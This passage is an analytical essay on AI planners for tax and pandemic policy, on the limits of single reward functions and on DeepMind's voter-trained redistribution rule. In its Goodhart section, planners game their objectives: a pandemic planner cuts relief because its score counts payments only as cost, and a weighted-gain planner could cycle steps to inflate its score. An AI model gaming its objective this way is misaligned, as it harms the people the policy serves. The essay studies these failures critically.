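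| Game | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI Economist method | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 46.4 (36,000) | 44.4 (51,000) | 44.7 (984,000) | 44.0 (587,000) |
| Clean Up | 35.6 (90,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 38.2 (2,003,000) |
| Escape Room | 25.3 (32) | 24.4 (34) | 23.5 (5,050) | 24.0 (4,840) |

The language models were much faster, although the step counts exclude the time players spend relearning after each policy change. The AI Economist's method still had the best final score in Clean Up. Both language models did worse in every game without the verbal description, so they were probably drawing on what they had read about problems like overharvesting. They also tended to make small changes to earlier answers and avoid extreme incentives. Both were small, cheap models, and current ones, which are far more capable, may not have this weakness.

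None of this makes the results more likely to hold for people, because a faster planner is still finding good rules for apple-picking programs.

### Personas that work, pay tax and vote

*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models to simulate the public as well. In its main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that newer ones have long since surpassed, plays up to 100 workers. Each worker has a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, or a 45-year-old teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty. The same model also plays the planner, which learns in context by reading a record of past tax rates and their results. It then proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points per bracket.

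The personas' skills and demographic details come from US census data, but a language model wrote their opinions. The team sampled characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the simulated population only approximates how these characteristics combine in real people. In one of the two set-ups, workers lose a fixed amount of utility when they judge a tax unsatisfactory, and language models chose the size of that penalty.

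The workers also do more than act in character. One of the published prompts tells a worker that working less has lowered its utility, so it should work more. A worker that follows this instruction is adjusting its labor to increase the value of a formula, much as an RL agent would.

The planner did worse than the Saez tax in both set-ups, although the abstract reports that it improves on it. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93 per cent over the actual US rates, and the Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets and workers who follow a conventional utility function. The comparison favoured Saez, since the team computed the Saez schedules by starting from the planner's solution and improving on it. Results also varied with the language model, with Llama reaching 90 per cent of the maximum welfare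 and GPT-4o reaching 98 per cent.

The most unusual part is the elections, in which workers read what each candidate promises and vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held their own utility at around 8,000, while the third had about 25 per cent less. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a poor one did.

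The majority exploited the minority without being programmed to. But the paper calls this a "textbook" outcome, and language models are trained on textbooks. The model may have reproduced a pattern from its training data instead of arriving at the behavior independently, and two election runs are too few to tell which happened. Experiments in which real participants vote are much better evidence of what voters choose.

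The paper also claims that elections mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can evolve along with the economy. This seems mistaken, because Lucas's point was about predicting how people will respond to a policy, and replacing the planner every year doesn't improve that prediction.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

The best argument for such personas is that language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about how people think and choose. Qu makes this argument in *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a prize essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Qu cites a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real people, and its answers closely matched those of the corresponding social groups. One experiment, equivalent to surveying more than 2,000 people, cost $29. The economist John Horton also repeated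 several classic experiments with language models in 2023 and found human-like preferences for fairness and for the status quo.

These results are encouraging, but they support less than a tax planner needs. A model that can answer a survey as a nurse would may not be able to predict how a nurse would change her working hours. The classic experiments date mostly from the 1980s, and many books and papers describe them, so a model may partly be reproducing results from its training text. That text can't include people's responses to a tax that nobody has tried. The people who wrote it also lived under the old policies, so the Lucas critique applies to a language model much as it does to a fitted equation.

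Qu acknowledges that language models change their answers after small changes in wording, reason badly with numbers and invent facts, and replies that humans do much the same. But a forecast depends on models making the same mistakes as people in the same situations. Qu also suggests running an experiment with several models and trusting what they agree on. This would expose a fault in one model, but not an error that all of them picked up from similar training text. Qu's better suggestion is to compare simulations with experiments on people wherever possible, and to rely on simulation alone only where such experiments are infeasible.

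The 2025 tax simulators offer little evidence that their policies would hold for real people. *LLM Economist* checks that its workers' skills closely match the distribution of American incomes, but those skills are an input to the simulation. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that uses a language model to tax 50 simulated households over ten years. It beat the Saez tax, the US rates and an untaxed economy on equality times productivity. The paper presents this as empirical validation, although the households were simulated. It also describes the planner's inflation rate of about 8 per cent as healthy, which few central banks would accept. The AI Economist's 2020 trial did use human players, and they often performed worse than the simulated workers.

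Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, sorts such evidence into levels. At the first level, the code solves its own equations correctly. At the second, it compares policies consistently inside the model. At the third, the model's parameters and behaviour match observed data, and at the fourth, its conclusions hold under real politics, law and strategic behaviour. The pandemic simulator has some evidence at the third level, because the team tested its forecasts on later data. The tax simulators mostly reach only the second.

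### When the planner finds the flaw

A simulator can match past data fairly well and still go wrong once a planner starts optimising in it. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam results, for example, may track learning quite well until schools start teaching to the exam. The Lucas critique is about people changing their behaviour, but Goodhart's law can operate even if nobody does, because optimisation itself favours policies that raise the score without advancing the real goal.

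The pandemic planner seems to have found one. In the period studied, the real federal government gave Americans $630 billion in direct payments, while the AI planner gave $35 billion on average. Trott and colleagues count this as part of the improvement, since the planner balanced deaths and unemployment better while paying out very little.

The federal planner paid so little because its economic score adds up the states' output, including the payments they receive, and subtracts the cost of borrowing the money for those payments. If production is 100 and borrowing a dollar costs $1.10, a payment of 10 changes the federal total to 100 + 10 − 11 = 99. Each payment therefore directly lowers the score. It can help the planner only by softening the economic blow to the states so that governors impose tighter restrictions.

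Real governments made these payments largely so that people who had lost their income could buy food and pay rent. The simulator has no hunger or eviction, and it models unemployment as affecting everyone in the same way, so cutting relief by 94 per cent looks like a saving. When the team weighted health four times as heavily relative to the economy, the planner paid out $4.4 trillion, about seven times the real $630 billion, but again to get tighter restrictions rather than to relieve hardship. Because the simulator leaves out most of what the money was for, it can't support the view, which some economists may hold, that the real amount was too much.

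The damage is plainer in the TaxAI simulator. When the government's goal was economic growth, one RL method pushed households to work more and consume less. In the final test, the richest tenth consumed about 190 times as much per household as the poorest half, and average utility was well below zero. Mi and colleagues noticed the damage because they tracked utility separately from the goal.

Nobody gets hurt when a planner goes wrong in a simulator, which is a good argument for using one. However, the argument covers only harms that the simulator records. In TaxAI, the problem appeared immediately in the utility figures. In the pandemic simulator, someone can see the problem only by noticing that the payments had a purpose the model left out.

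### Knowledge that never reaches the planner

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that data could ever be enough, even if better data might fix a missing variable. In 1945 he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a farmer knows which corner of a field floods. The planner's main difficulty is therefore obtaining the facts rather than doing the calculation, because nobody has them all and they change while the planner is collecting them.

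In a related argument, the political scientist James C. Scott wrote in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states simplify what they govern so they can count and control it, and then reshape reality to fit the simplification. His best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because the state wanted timber. The first trees grew very well, but later generations did badly because the foresters had cleared away the variety and undergrowth that kept the soil healthy.

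TaxAI builds such a simplification into its government. To keep the problem manageable, the government observes the wage rate and the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest tenth and the poorest half of households. It doesn't observe the 40 per cent in between. In the growth experiment, that group paid more income tax per household than the rich or the poor. Real middle-income households would want to know whether the omission caused this, but the published results can't show whether it did.

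Hayek was arguing against planners who decide what an economy produces, so his objection applies less to a planner that sets a tax schedule or an interest rate. Such a planner leaves shopkeepers and farmers free to use what they know, and needs only a good estimate of how they will respond in total. Governments already set taxes and interest rates without perfect knowledge. Markets can also fail to reveal knowledge, especially about things without a price, such as clean air.

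In the 1930s, the economist Oskar Lange replied to critics of planning that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when there was a shortage and lowering it when there was a surplus. RL looks like a modern version of this idea, but an RL planner usually experiments in a simulator, which contains only what its designers already knew. Lange's board would have experimented on the real economy, where actual shortages would have exposed its errors.

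### A contest between planning and markets

In 2026, Fernández Salguero compared planning and markets in a simulated economy with 150 sectors that supply one another, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner estimates demand from noisy data, solves equations for how much each sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. It doesn't use RL. In the market system, firms respond to prices. A third system is the same market with stronger protection against shocks. A separate program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and violations of rights.

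The planner did best in every test. Its average loss in the main set of economies was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the improved market. It also did best in 100 further economies and against a program that searched for shocks to defeat it.

Fernández Salguero then explains why this proves little. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm and no firm can enter them, but the planner can order production in every sector. The planner also knows which sectors supply which, and it receives an average of the local information that Hayek thought a centre could not collect. Its estimates of demand are off by only about 3 per cent. The code fixes its rights violations at zero, so no test could find one. It also has a rule for protecting essential goods, while the market has no reserves or rationing.

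In the benchmark, solving the production equations for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, so the size of the calculation is no longer a serious objection to planning. But Fernández Salguero calls the question of whether planning or markets work better as institutions unresolved. A fairer test would give both sides the same technology, let firms enter empty sectors, and give each participant only the information that someone in that position would have. Fernández Salguero expects the planner to win less often under those conditions.

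## Which political values can a single number express?

Even a simulator that predicted people's behaviour perfectly would not determine what the planner should aim for. Suppose a government must choose among three tax schedules for a society of three people, and knows what income each person would have under each schedule.

| Tax schedule | Incomes | Total income | Equality times productivity | Lowest income |
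|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10, 30, 80 | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| Moderate | 26, 36, 42 | 104 | 88 | 26 |
| Heavy | 28, 28, 40 | 96 | 84 | 28 |

The light schedule scores highest on total income, the moderate one on equality times productivity, and the heavy one on the lowest income. Better forecasts can't settle which schedule is best, because all three measures use the same forecast. Each measure is a single number that a planner could maximise, so a single number can express quite different political views, including strong concern for the poor. The approach has other limits, some of them less obvious than its critics suggest.

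### What equality times productivity rewards

For the AI Economist's four workers, equality times productivity turned out to be a weighted sum of their coins. The same holds for any number of people, N. Zheng and colleagues define equality as 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where G is the Gini index, and productivity is total income, S. By the definition of the Gini index, G × N × S equals D, the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people. Multiplying equality by productivity therefore gives

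S − D/(N − 1)

Under the light schedule the gaps are 20, 50 and 70, so the score is 120 − 140/2 = 50.

Now rank people from the poorest (k = 1) to the richest (k = N). Person k is richer than k − 1 people and poorer than N − k people, so that person's income enters D with a plus sign k − 1 times and with a minus sign N − k times. Collecting the terms gives

equality × productivity = Σ xₖ × 2(N − k)/(N − 1)

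where xₖ is the income of person k. With three people the weights are 2, 1 and 0, and the moderate schedule scores 2 × 26 + 36 = 88. However many people there are, the poorest person's coin counts double, the richest person's counts for nothing, and the weights fall in equal steps in between.

This objective has some odd consequences. The weights depend only on rank, so the poorest person counts double whether that person is starving or is rich but has less than the others. Some waste also leaves the score unchanged. If 6 of the richest person's 42 coins vanished under the moderate schedule, the score would still be 88.

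The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar measure in 1976, average income times (1 − G). If we use total income instead of the average, which doesn't affect the ranking here, the weights are (2(N − k) + 1)/N, or 5/3, 1 and 1/3 for three people. The three schedules score 73.3, 93.3 and 88, so the order is the same, but losing those 6 coins now lowers the score by 2 points. The two measures differ only by the factor N/(N − 1) in front of the Gini index. In a country of millions, that factor is almost exactly 1, and the richest person's income has almost no weight under either measure.

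### Which goals fit a reward function

Scoring a list of incomes is easier than what an RL planner does, which is to add up rewards over time and average them over chance. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one number received step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for this to hold. They start with a person's preferences between possible histories of the world, including gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces those preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

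- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two options, and may be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared at all violates this.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. One person's considered goals usually satisfy this, but majority votes may not, which matters for letting people choose the objective.
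- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

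The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice in the 1940s, and they guarantee a score for each complete history. The last one allows that score to be split into rewards for single steps, none of which depends on what came before.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a planner with several goals, each with its own reward function. They find that a single reward function can rank all possible learned policies in the same order as the combined goal only if that goal is a weighted sum of the separate ones. Combining goals into a single number, known as scalarisation, therefore means fixing how much of one goal makes up for a loss in another.

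Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and each of its members judge gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The test in this result is demanding because a single reward must rank every learned policy correctly, including bad ones. There is nearly always a reward function that makes one particular policy come out best. But a designer who could write that reward would already know which policy is best, and a planner in a complex economy rarely finds the best policy anyway, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies the planner does find.

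### Absolute priorities

Politicians often say that ending hunger comes first and that growth matters only after that. Taken literally, this is a lexical priority, which ranks policies by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express such a priority, except in trivial cases such as two goals that always agree.

A weighted sum cannot give preventing famine absolute priority over growth if the risk of famine can vary continuously. Suppose the reward is growth minus 1,000 times the probability of a famine. Raising that probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the reward by 1 point, so the planner will accept the increase in return for 2 points of growth. A larger weight makes the planner more cautious, but some smaller increase in risk will always be worth accepting. A weight of 1,000 would be enough if the risk could change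 only in steps of one percentage point and growth could never add more than 5 points, but real policies can shift a risk by any amount.

A defender of RL can reply that hardly anyone holds such an absolute priority. A government that did would give up all economic growth to reduce the probability of a famine by one in a billion. People who say "safety first" probably mean that safety has a very large weight, and a reward function can express that. I expect this reply to persuade most people about risk. It is less persuasive about rights, because many people object to trading rights for other goods on any terms.

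### Rights and fair chances

Bowling and colleagues use two similar examples to show that goals with constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity. Their example for independence has the same form as this one. Suppose a city collects unpaid water bills and may wrongly cut off at most 50 households a year on average. A careful programme recovers $5 million and cuts off nobody wrongly, while a harsh one recovers $10 million and wrongly cuts off 100 households. The city has to choose the careful programme. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the chosen programme runs at all. The harsh programme then wrongly cuts off 50 households on average, which is within the limit, and recovers $5 million on average, against $2.5 million for the careful one. The city now chooses the harsh programme, although independence requires the coin toss to make no difference to its choice.

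The example also shows a weakness in the constraint, which limits the average number of wrongful disconnections but doesn't protect any particular household. Most people would say that a household has a right not to lose its water by mistake, and that a coin toss beforehand doesn't make 100 wrongful disconnections acceptable.

Giving people fair chances also conflicts with independence. Suppose a good school has one place left and two children have equal claims to it. Many people think the school should draw lots. But if giving the place to either child scores 1, drawing lots also scores 1, because its score is the average of the two outcomes' scores. A planner that maximises expected reward therefore has no reason to prefer the lottery to choosing one child outright. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

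Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward generally can't maximise the lowest of several expected totals. In the school example, the lottery gives each child an expected total of one half, so the lowest is one half, compared with zero if the school picks a child itself. A single reward can still maximise the lowest income that people actually end up with, as in the last column of the opening table, provided that the simulator records everyone's income. It can therefore express concern for whoever turns out to be poorest, but has difficulty expressing the view that everyone should have had an equal chance.

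### Goals that depend on the past

A city that can repair the roads of one district each year might consider north then south just as fair as south then north, and either order fairer than repairing the same district twice. A reward that depends only on the year and the district can't express this. The totals for the two fair orders add up to the same sum as the totals for north twice and south twice, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So if both fair orders achieve the highest possible total, both unfair ones must too.

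Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A government managing pensions might well have the same preference. Economists model such caution by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each further unit adds less value. But RL adds up rewards step by step, and Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories when the discount factor is at least 0.5.

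The remedy for both problems is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If the state includes last year's district, the designer can reward a change. If it includes the running total, the reward can shrink as the total grows, much as an extra coin adds less utility for a worker in the AI Economist who already has many.

The remedy works for promises and for compensation owed to people the state has wronged, but only if the designer thought to record them. A planner can't take into account a promise that no database contains, although a court could hear evidence about it. Bowling and colleagues also point out that a reward that depends on the entire history may be impossible to compute in practice.

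### What could have happened

Some political values concern what could happen, even if it never does. Freedom to leave a country matters even to people who never leave. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Skalse and Abate use the term "modal" for tasks that depend on what is possible. Their example is an instruction that the system should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. A political counterpart would be a requirement that a government always be able to reverse a reform.

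An ordinary reward function responds to what happens, whereas a modal goal depends on what could happen. Skalse and Abate show that a designer who knows exactly how the environment works can write an ordinary reward that matches any modal goal, by working out in advance, for example, which states the agent can return from. But no single ordinary reward matches the goal in every environment, unless the goal only appears to depend on what could happen.

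That is only partly reassuring for the planners in this field. Their designers wrote the simulator, so they can mark the states from which a simulated government could still repeal its tax. But those marks may be wrong in the real economy, where a reform that is reversible on paper may have bankrupted the firms that depended on the old rules.

### A tax on tall people

The limits discussed so far concern the form a goal can take. Economists have argued for longer about what the goal should include, and whether anything other than people's well-being should count.

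*The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) shows that the standard utilitarian approach implies taxing taller people more. A government can't observe earning power, so it taxes earnings, which discourages work. Height is correlated with wages, and nobody can become shorter to save tax. A government can therefore use a height tax to move money towards people who tend to have lower earning power, without discouraging anyone from working.

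Their data cover 1,738 white American men in their thirties in 1996. Those taller than 72 inches earned $17.28 an hour on average, while those shorter than 70 inches earned $14.84, a difference of 16 per cent. On these figures, a tall man who earns $50,000 should pay $4,500 more tax than a short man with the same income. Mankiw and Weinzierl note that a height tax would follow from any welfare function that is concave in individual utilities, so the argument does not depend on simply adding utilities up. Such functions include many that give extra weight to the badly off.

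"The Optimal Taxation of Height" shows that a standard utilitarian framework would tax tall people more than short people with the same income. Readers can conclude that governments could use more personal traits in setting taxes, or that the framework leaves out something people believe about justice. The second reading fits most people's reaction better, but the missing belief is hard to state. It can't be that taxes should depend on income alone, because tax codes already take account of children and medical expenses. Those expenses and children seem relevant because they affect what a family needs, whereas height only affects a prediction of what someone could earn.

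An RL planner with a utilitarian reward and access to people's heights could find this tax without anyone suggesting it, because the tax would raise its reward. The AI Economist could not, because it had to apply the same tax schedule to everyone. That protection came from a limit on the planner's actions, since its reward did not penalize taxing people by their traits.

### Weights for fairness and desert

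Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, try to bring people's beliefs about fairness into tax theory. In a 2014 presentation of the work, they say the standard approach does not distinguish earned income from luck, consider what people would have done without the tax, or account for the objection to taxing traits such as height. It also recommends complete redistribution if taxes don't affect how much people work, which many people would consider unfair to those who worked more.

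One approach gives each person a weight, set directly by an ethical judgement, for the value to society of that person having one more coin. A small reform that leaves revenue unchanged is an improvement if the tax changes, each multiplied by the person's weight, add up to less than zero. Libertarian weights are higher for people who already pay a lot of tax, while poverty weights are zero for everyone who isn't below the poverty line. Other weights could depend on how much someone would have worked in a world without taxes. The Saez formula for tax rates has the same form whichever weights are used.

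In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2021) proves that unless generalized welfare weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, they rank some tax policies in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. This limits which theories of justice the weights can consistently put into a planner, even though they seem able to accommodate almost any.

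An invented example with libertarian weights shows how this happens. Ann and Bob both earn 4 coins an hour, and the utility of each is after-tax income minus h²/2, as in the earlier example of two workers. Ann pays a fixed tax of 5 coins. Bob pays half of his earnings and gets 1 coin back. The high rate makes him work less, so he pays only 3 coins on balance, and both have a utility of 3. The government then takes four steps, and total revenue after each is 8 coins:

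1. Ann pays more tax, so her coins count for more. Moving half a coin from Bob to Ann is an improvement.
2. The government swaps their tax arrangements and adjusts the fixed amounts so that neither gains or loses. By the weights, this is neither better nor worse, but Bob now pays more tax than Ann.
3. Bob's coins now count for more, so moving half a coin from Ann back to Bob is an improvement.
4. The government swaps the arrangements back, and again nobody gains or loses.

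Both steps counted as improvements, yet together they return everything to where it started. A planner rewarded for each weighted gain could repeat the steps forever, and its score would keep rising while nobody's life improved. The AI Economist avoids this flaw because its reward is the change in a single welfare function, so the rewards for any series of steps that leads back to the starting point sum to zero, ignoring discounting.

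The circle depends on Ann and Bob changing how much they work. In an earlier version of the paper, Sher shows that libertarian weights are consistent if incomes are fixed, because any change in the tax someone pays then changes how well off that person is.

Sher argues that circular rankings remain a problem even if a government uses the weights only to judge small changes to its present tax system, rather than to rank all possible systems. They can appear even among very similar policies, and if the present system turns out to need reform, the government will have to examine others. Limiting the weights to small changes is even harder to defend for RL, since a planner compares an enormous number of schedules in training and needs a consistent way to rank them.

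### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

Sher traces the difficulty to a 2001 argument by the law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They argued that if a method of judging policies gives weight to anything besides people's well-being, following it will sometimes mean choosing a policy that makes everyone worse off.

Suppose each person would be exactly as well off under a tax system with a height tax as under one without. A government that values fairness for its own sake ranks the system without the height tax higher. If that fairness is worth anything, the government should still choose this system even when it takes a tiny amount from every person. Choosing a system that leaves everyone worse off violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a change that benefits everybody is an improvement.

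Kaplow and Shavell conclude that governments should judge policies by well-being alone. Sen had pointed out the same conflict decades earlier, but concluded instead that the Pareto principle isn't always right. As Sher recounts, Marc Fleurbaey and colleagues have argued that a welfare function can respect the principle and still include many ideas of fairness. But they don't dispute the central step, that such a function must rank two policies equally if each person is equally well off under both, however unfair one of them may be.

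The argument gives a designer a respectable reason to put only well-being in the reward, since including fairness can make everyone worse off. But it doesn't help the designer choose between welfare functions. None of the three schedules in the opening table makes everybody better off than another does, so the Pareto principle can't rank them. Most real disputes about tax are of this kind. A policy that makes everyone worse off for the sake of fairness is possible, but hard to find in an actual budget.

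RL is also neutral in this dispute, because a reward function doesn't have to be a welfare function. A designer can subtract 10 points each time two people with the same income pay different taxes, and the resulting goal can satisfy all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms. Sher similarly sketches a consistent ranking for tax theory that weighs people's well-being against libertarian rights and may sometimes leave everyone slightly worse off. A single number can therefore include fairness as one good among others, though a planner with such a reward would still tax height if the gain were large enough.

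### Keeping the goals separate

Another reply is to combine the goals later. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues for multi-objective RL, in which the system receives a separate reward for each goal.

A multi-objective system can find compromises that weighted sums miss. Suppose a city council can use a piece of land for housing, a park, or a mixture of the two. Housing scores 10 for tenants and 0 for park users, the park scores 0 and 10, and the mixture scores 4 and 4. If the council uses weights that add up to 1, the mixture always gets a weighted score of 4, while either housing or the park gets at least 5, so the mixture never wins. Yet the council might reasonably choose the mixture so that neither group is left with nothing. A multi-objective system can show the council all three options with both scores.

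Vamplew and colleagues also point out that such a system can learn about several priorities at once, so it can adapt quickly when they change. After an election, a government could choose a different policy from the set without training a new planner. The JUSTICE climate model moves toward this by using 100 weightings of temperature and output, although each one still combines the two into a weighted sum.

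Another option is to use several rewards and set a minimum level for each as a constraint. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) counts a learned policy as acceptable if it reaches every minimum. Miura proves that such minimums can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that the policies don't act at random and that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. In the road example, a minimum for repairs in the north and another for the south are enough to accept both fair orders and reject both unfair ones, without any record of last year's district.

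Minimum levels suit political commitments such as a basic income or a cap on pollution. They protect rights less well because they usually apply to averages, as with the wrongly disconnected households. For a right, it is safer to remove the forbidden action from the planner's options, as The AI Economist does with separate tax schedules for different people. This works only for actions the designer can identify in advance, so forbidding any tax that drives a family out of its home is much harder than forbidding a tax rate above 60 per cent.

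RL methods already exist for many of these richer goals, including lexical priorities and minimum levels, so the limits of a single reward are not limits of RL as a whole. But *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to specify a goal and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Someone also still has to set the minimum levels or choose from the list of compromises. Multi-objective RL lets people make that decision when they can see the consequences, which is better than guessing the weights beforehand.

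### The weights in every budget

Defenders of reward functions also reply that governments already make these trade-offs but avoid writing them down. A government that picks the heavy schedule over the moderate one leaves the poorest person with 2 more coins, the middle person with 8 fewer, and the richest with 2 fewer. If it values a coin equally for the middle and richest people, it has acted as if a coin for the poorest were worth at least five coins for either of them.

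Economists can do the same with real tax rates by using the Saez formula backwards. Suppose the marginal rate at some high income is 40 per cent, a is 2 and the elasticity is 0.4. The formula then gives G = 0.47, so the government acts as if a coin for people above that income were worth 47 per cent as much as a coin for the average person. If the elasticity is really 1, the same rate gives G = −0.33. It is more likely that the government underestimated how strongly people respond to taxes than that it considers it good for high earners to lose money even when nobody receives it, which is what a negative G literally means. Like the priorities that Trott and colleagues inferred from governors' pandemic policies, these weights depend on both a government's values and its beliefs.

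Governments already trade lives against other goods, which answers the complaint that only a machine would do so. A budget that spends on roads instead of hospitals accepts some number of deaths, whether or not anyone calculates it. Voters can dispute the weight given to those deaths more easily if it is published.

But implied weights describe a choice already made, whatever the reason for it. A parliament might have chosen the heavy schedule because it had promised the poorest person 28 coins, without believing that a coin for that person was worth five for anyone else. Next year, with no promise to keep, it could choose the moderate schedule without contradicting itself. A planner with the five-to-one weight in its reward would keep applying that weight to every later decision, including ones the parliament never considered.

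## Can the people affected choose the objective by voting?

A designer who can't decide between total income and the lowest income could let the people affected vote. Suppose the three people in the earlier tax example compare two schedules at a time and vote for the one that gives them the higher income. The moderate schedule beats the light one by two votes to one, because the poorest and the middle person both earn more under it. It also beats the heavy one by two to one, because the middle and the richest person both earn more under it. The group can therefore choose a schedule without anyone having to state how much equality is worth.

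In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built a planner whose reward is the number of votes its rule receives. Unlike nearly all the planners described so far, this one was tested on thousands of people playing for real money.

### Four players and a shared fund

A game lasts ten rounds. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among them. One player, the head, starts each round with 10 coins. The other three, the tails, all start with the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

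The referee's rule determines whether players gain by contributing. If the referee always divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Koster and colleagues call this rule strict egalitarian and compare it with two others. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins each player contributes, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

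Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is the best of the three for the tail players here, but it gives the head player little reason to contribute. Including the coins kept back, the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins after contributing 5, 8.8 after contributing everything, and 10 after contributing nothing. In a first experiment with 756 people, tail players learned to contribute more under this rule, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a referee has to please the three poorer tail players while keeping the richer head player contributing.

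### Learning from imitation voters

Training on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. The team instead used records of about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitate how people contribute. For the votes they used a formula. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the player received relative to their own coins, so a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

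p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is what the player receives from the fund over the whole game under A, minus the same amount under B, divided by the player's coins per round. If A pays 4 coins more, a player with 4 coins a round votes for it with a probability of 80 per cent, and the head player with a probability of 64 per cent. An extra coin therefore usually wins more support from a poor player than from a rich one. This works much like a welfare weight, except that the team took it from people's behaviour and not from an ethical judgement.

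The planner is a neural network that takes as input what each player has and contributes in the current round, and outputs four shares of the fund. During training it competed for simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among mixtures of the three rules.

### How people voted

The team then froze the learned policy and recruited new players in Britain and the United States. Each group of four played ten rounds with equal division and ten under each of two referees, without being told how the referees worked. The players then voted, and a lottery weighted by their votes picked the referee for a paid bonus game. If three players chose the same referee, it had a 75 per cent chance of being picked. The first three experiments involved 4,776 people, and a smaller fourth one used human referees.

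| Rival | Votes for the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

All five margins were statistically significant, but the one over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the players were. The learned policy won 64.5 per cent of votes when everyone had 10 coins and 47.4 per cent in the two most unequal settings combined, where the team found no reliable preference. According to the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the learned policy won 162 of 372 votes (43.5 per cent) when the tail players had only 2 coins each. This was its worst result, in the setting where players had the most reason to disagree about redistribution.

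The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote. They underpaid tail players who gave generously from the little they had, and were less willing than the planner to pay the head player very little. But they had practised on only a few games, while the planner had trained on about five million simulated ones.

### Why the rule was popular

The winning rule is roughly liberal egalitarian, but players who contribute less than about half their coins get almost nothing back. The team deliberately gave the planner no memory, so the rule can't penalize players for what they did in earlier rounds, and the whole rule fits on a two-dimensional chart.

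In a questionnaire after the vote, players' choices were related to which referee they thought was fairer and which they thought would make everyone better off, but by far the strongest predictor was which one they thought would make them personally better off. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". A high vote share therefore shows mainly that many players expected to gain, which is weaker evidence of fairness than the word "democratic" might suggest.

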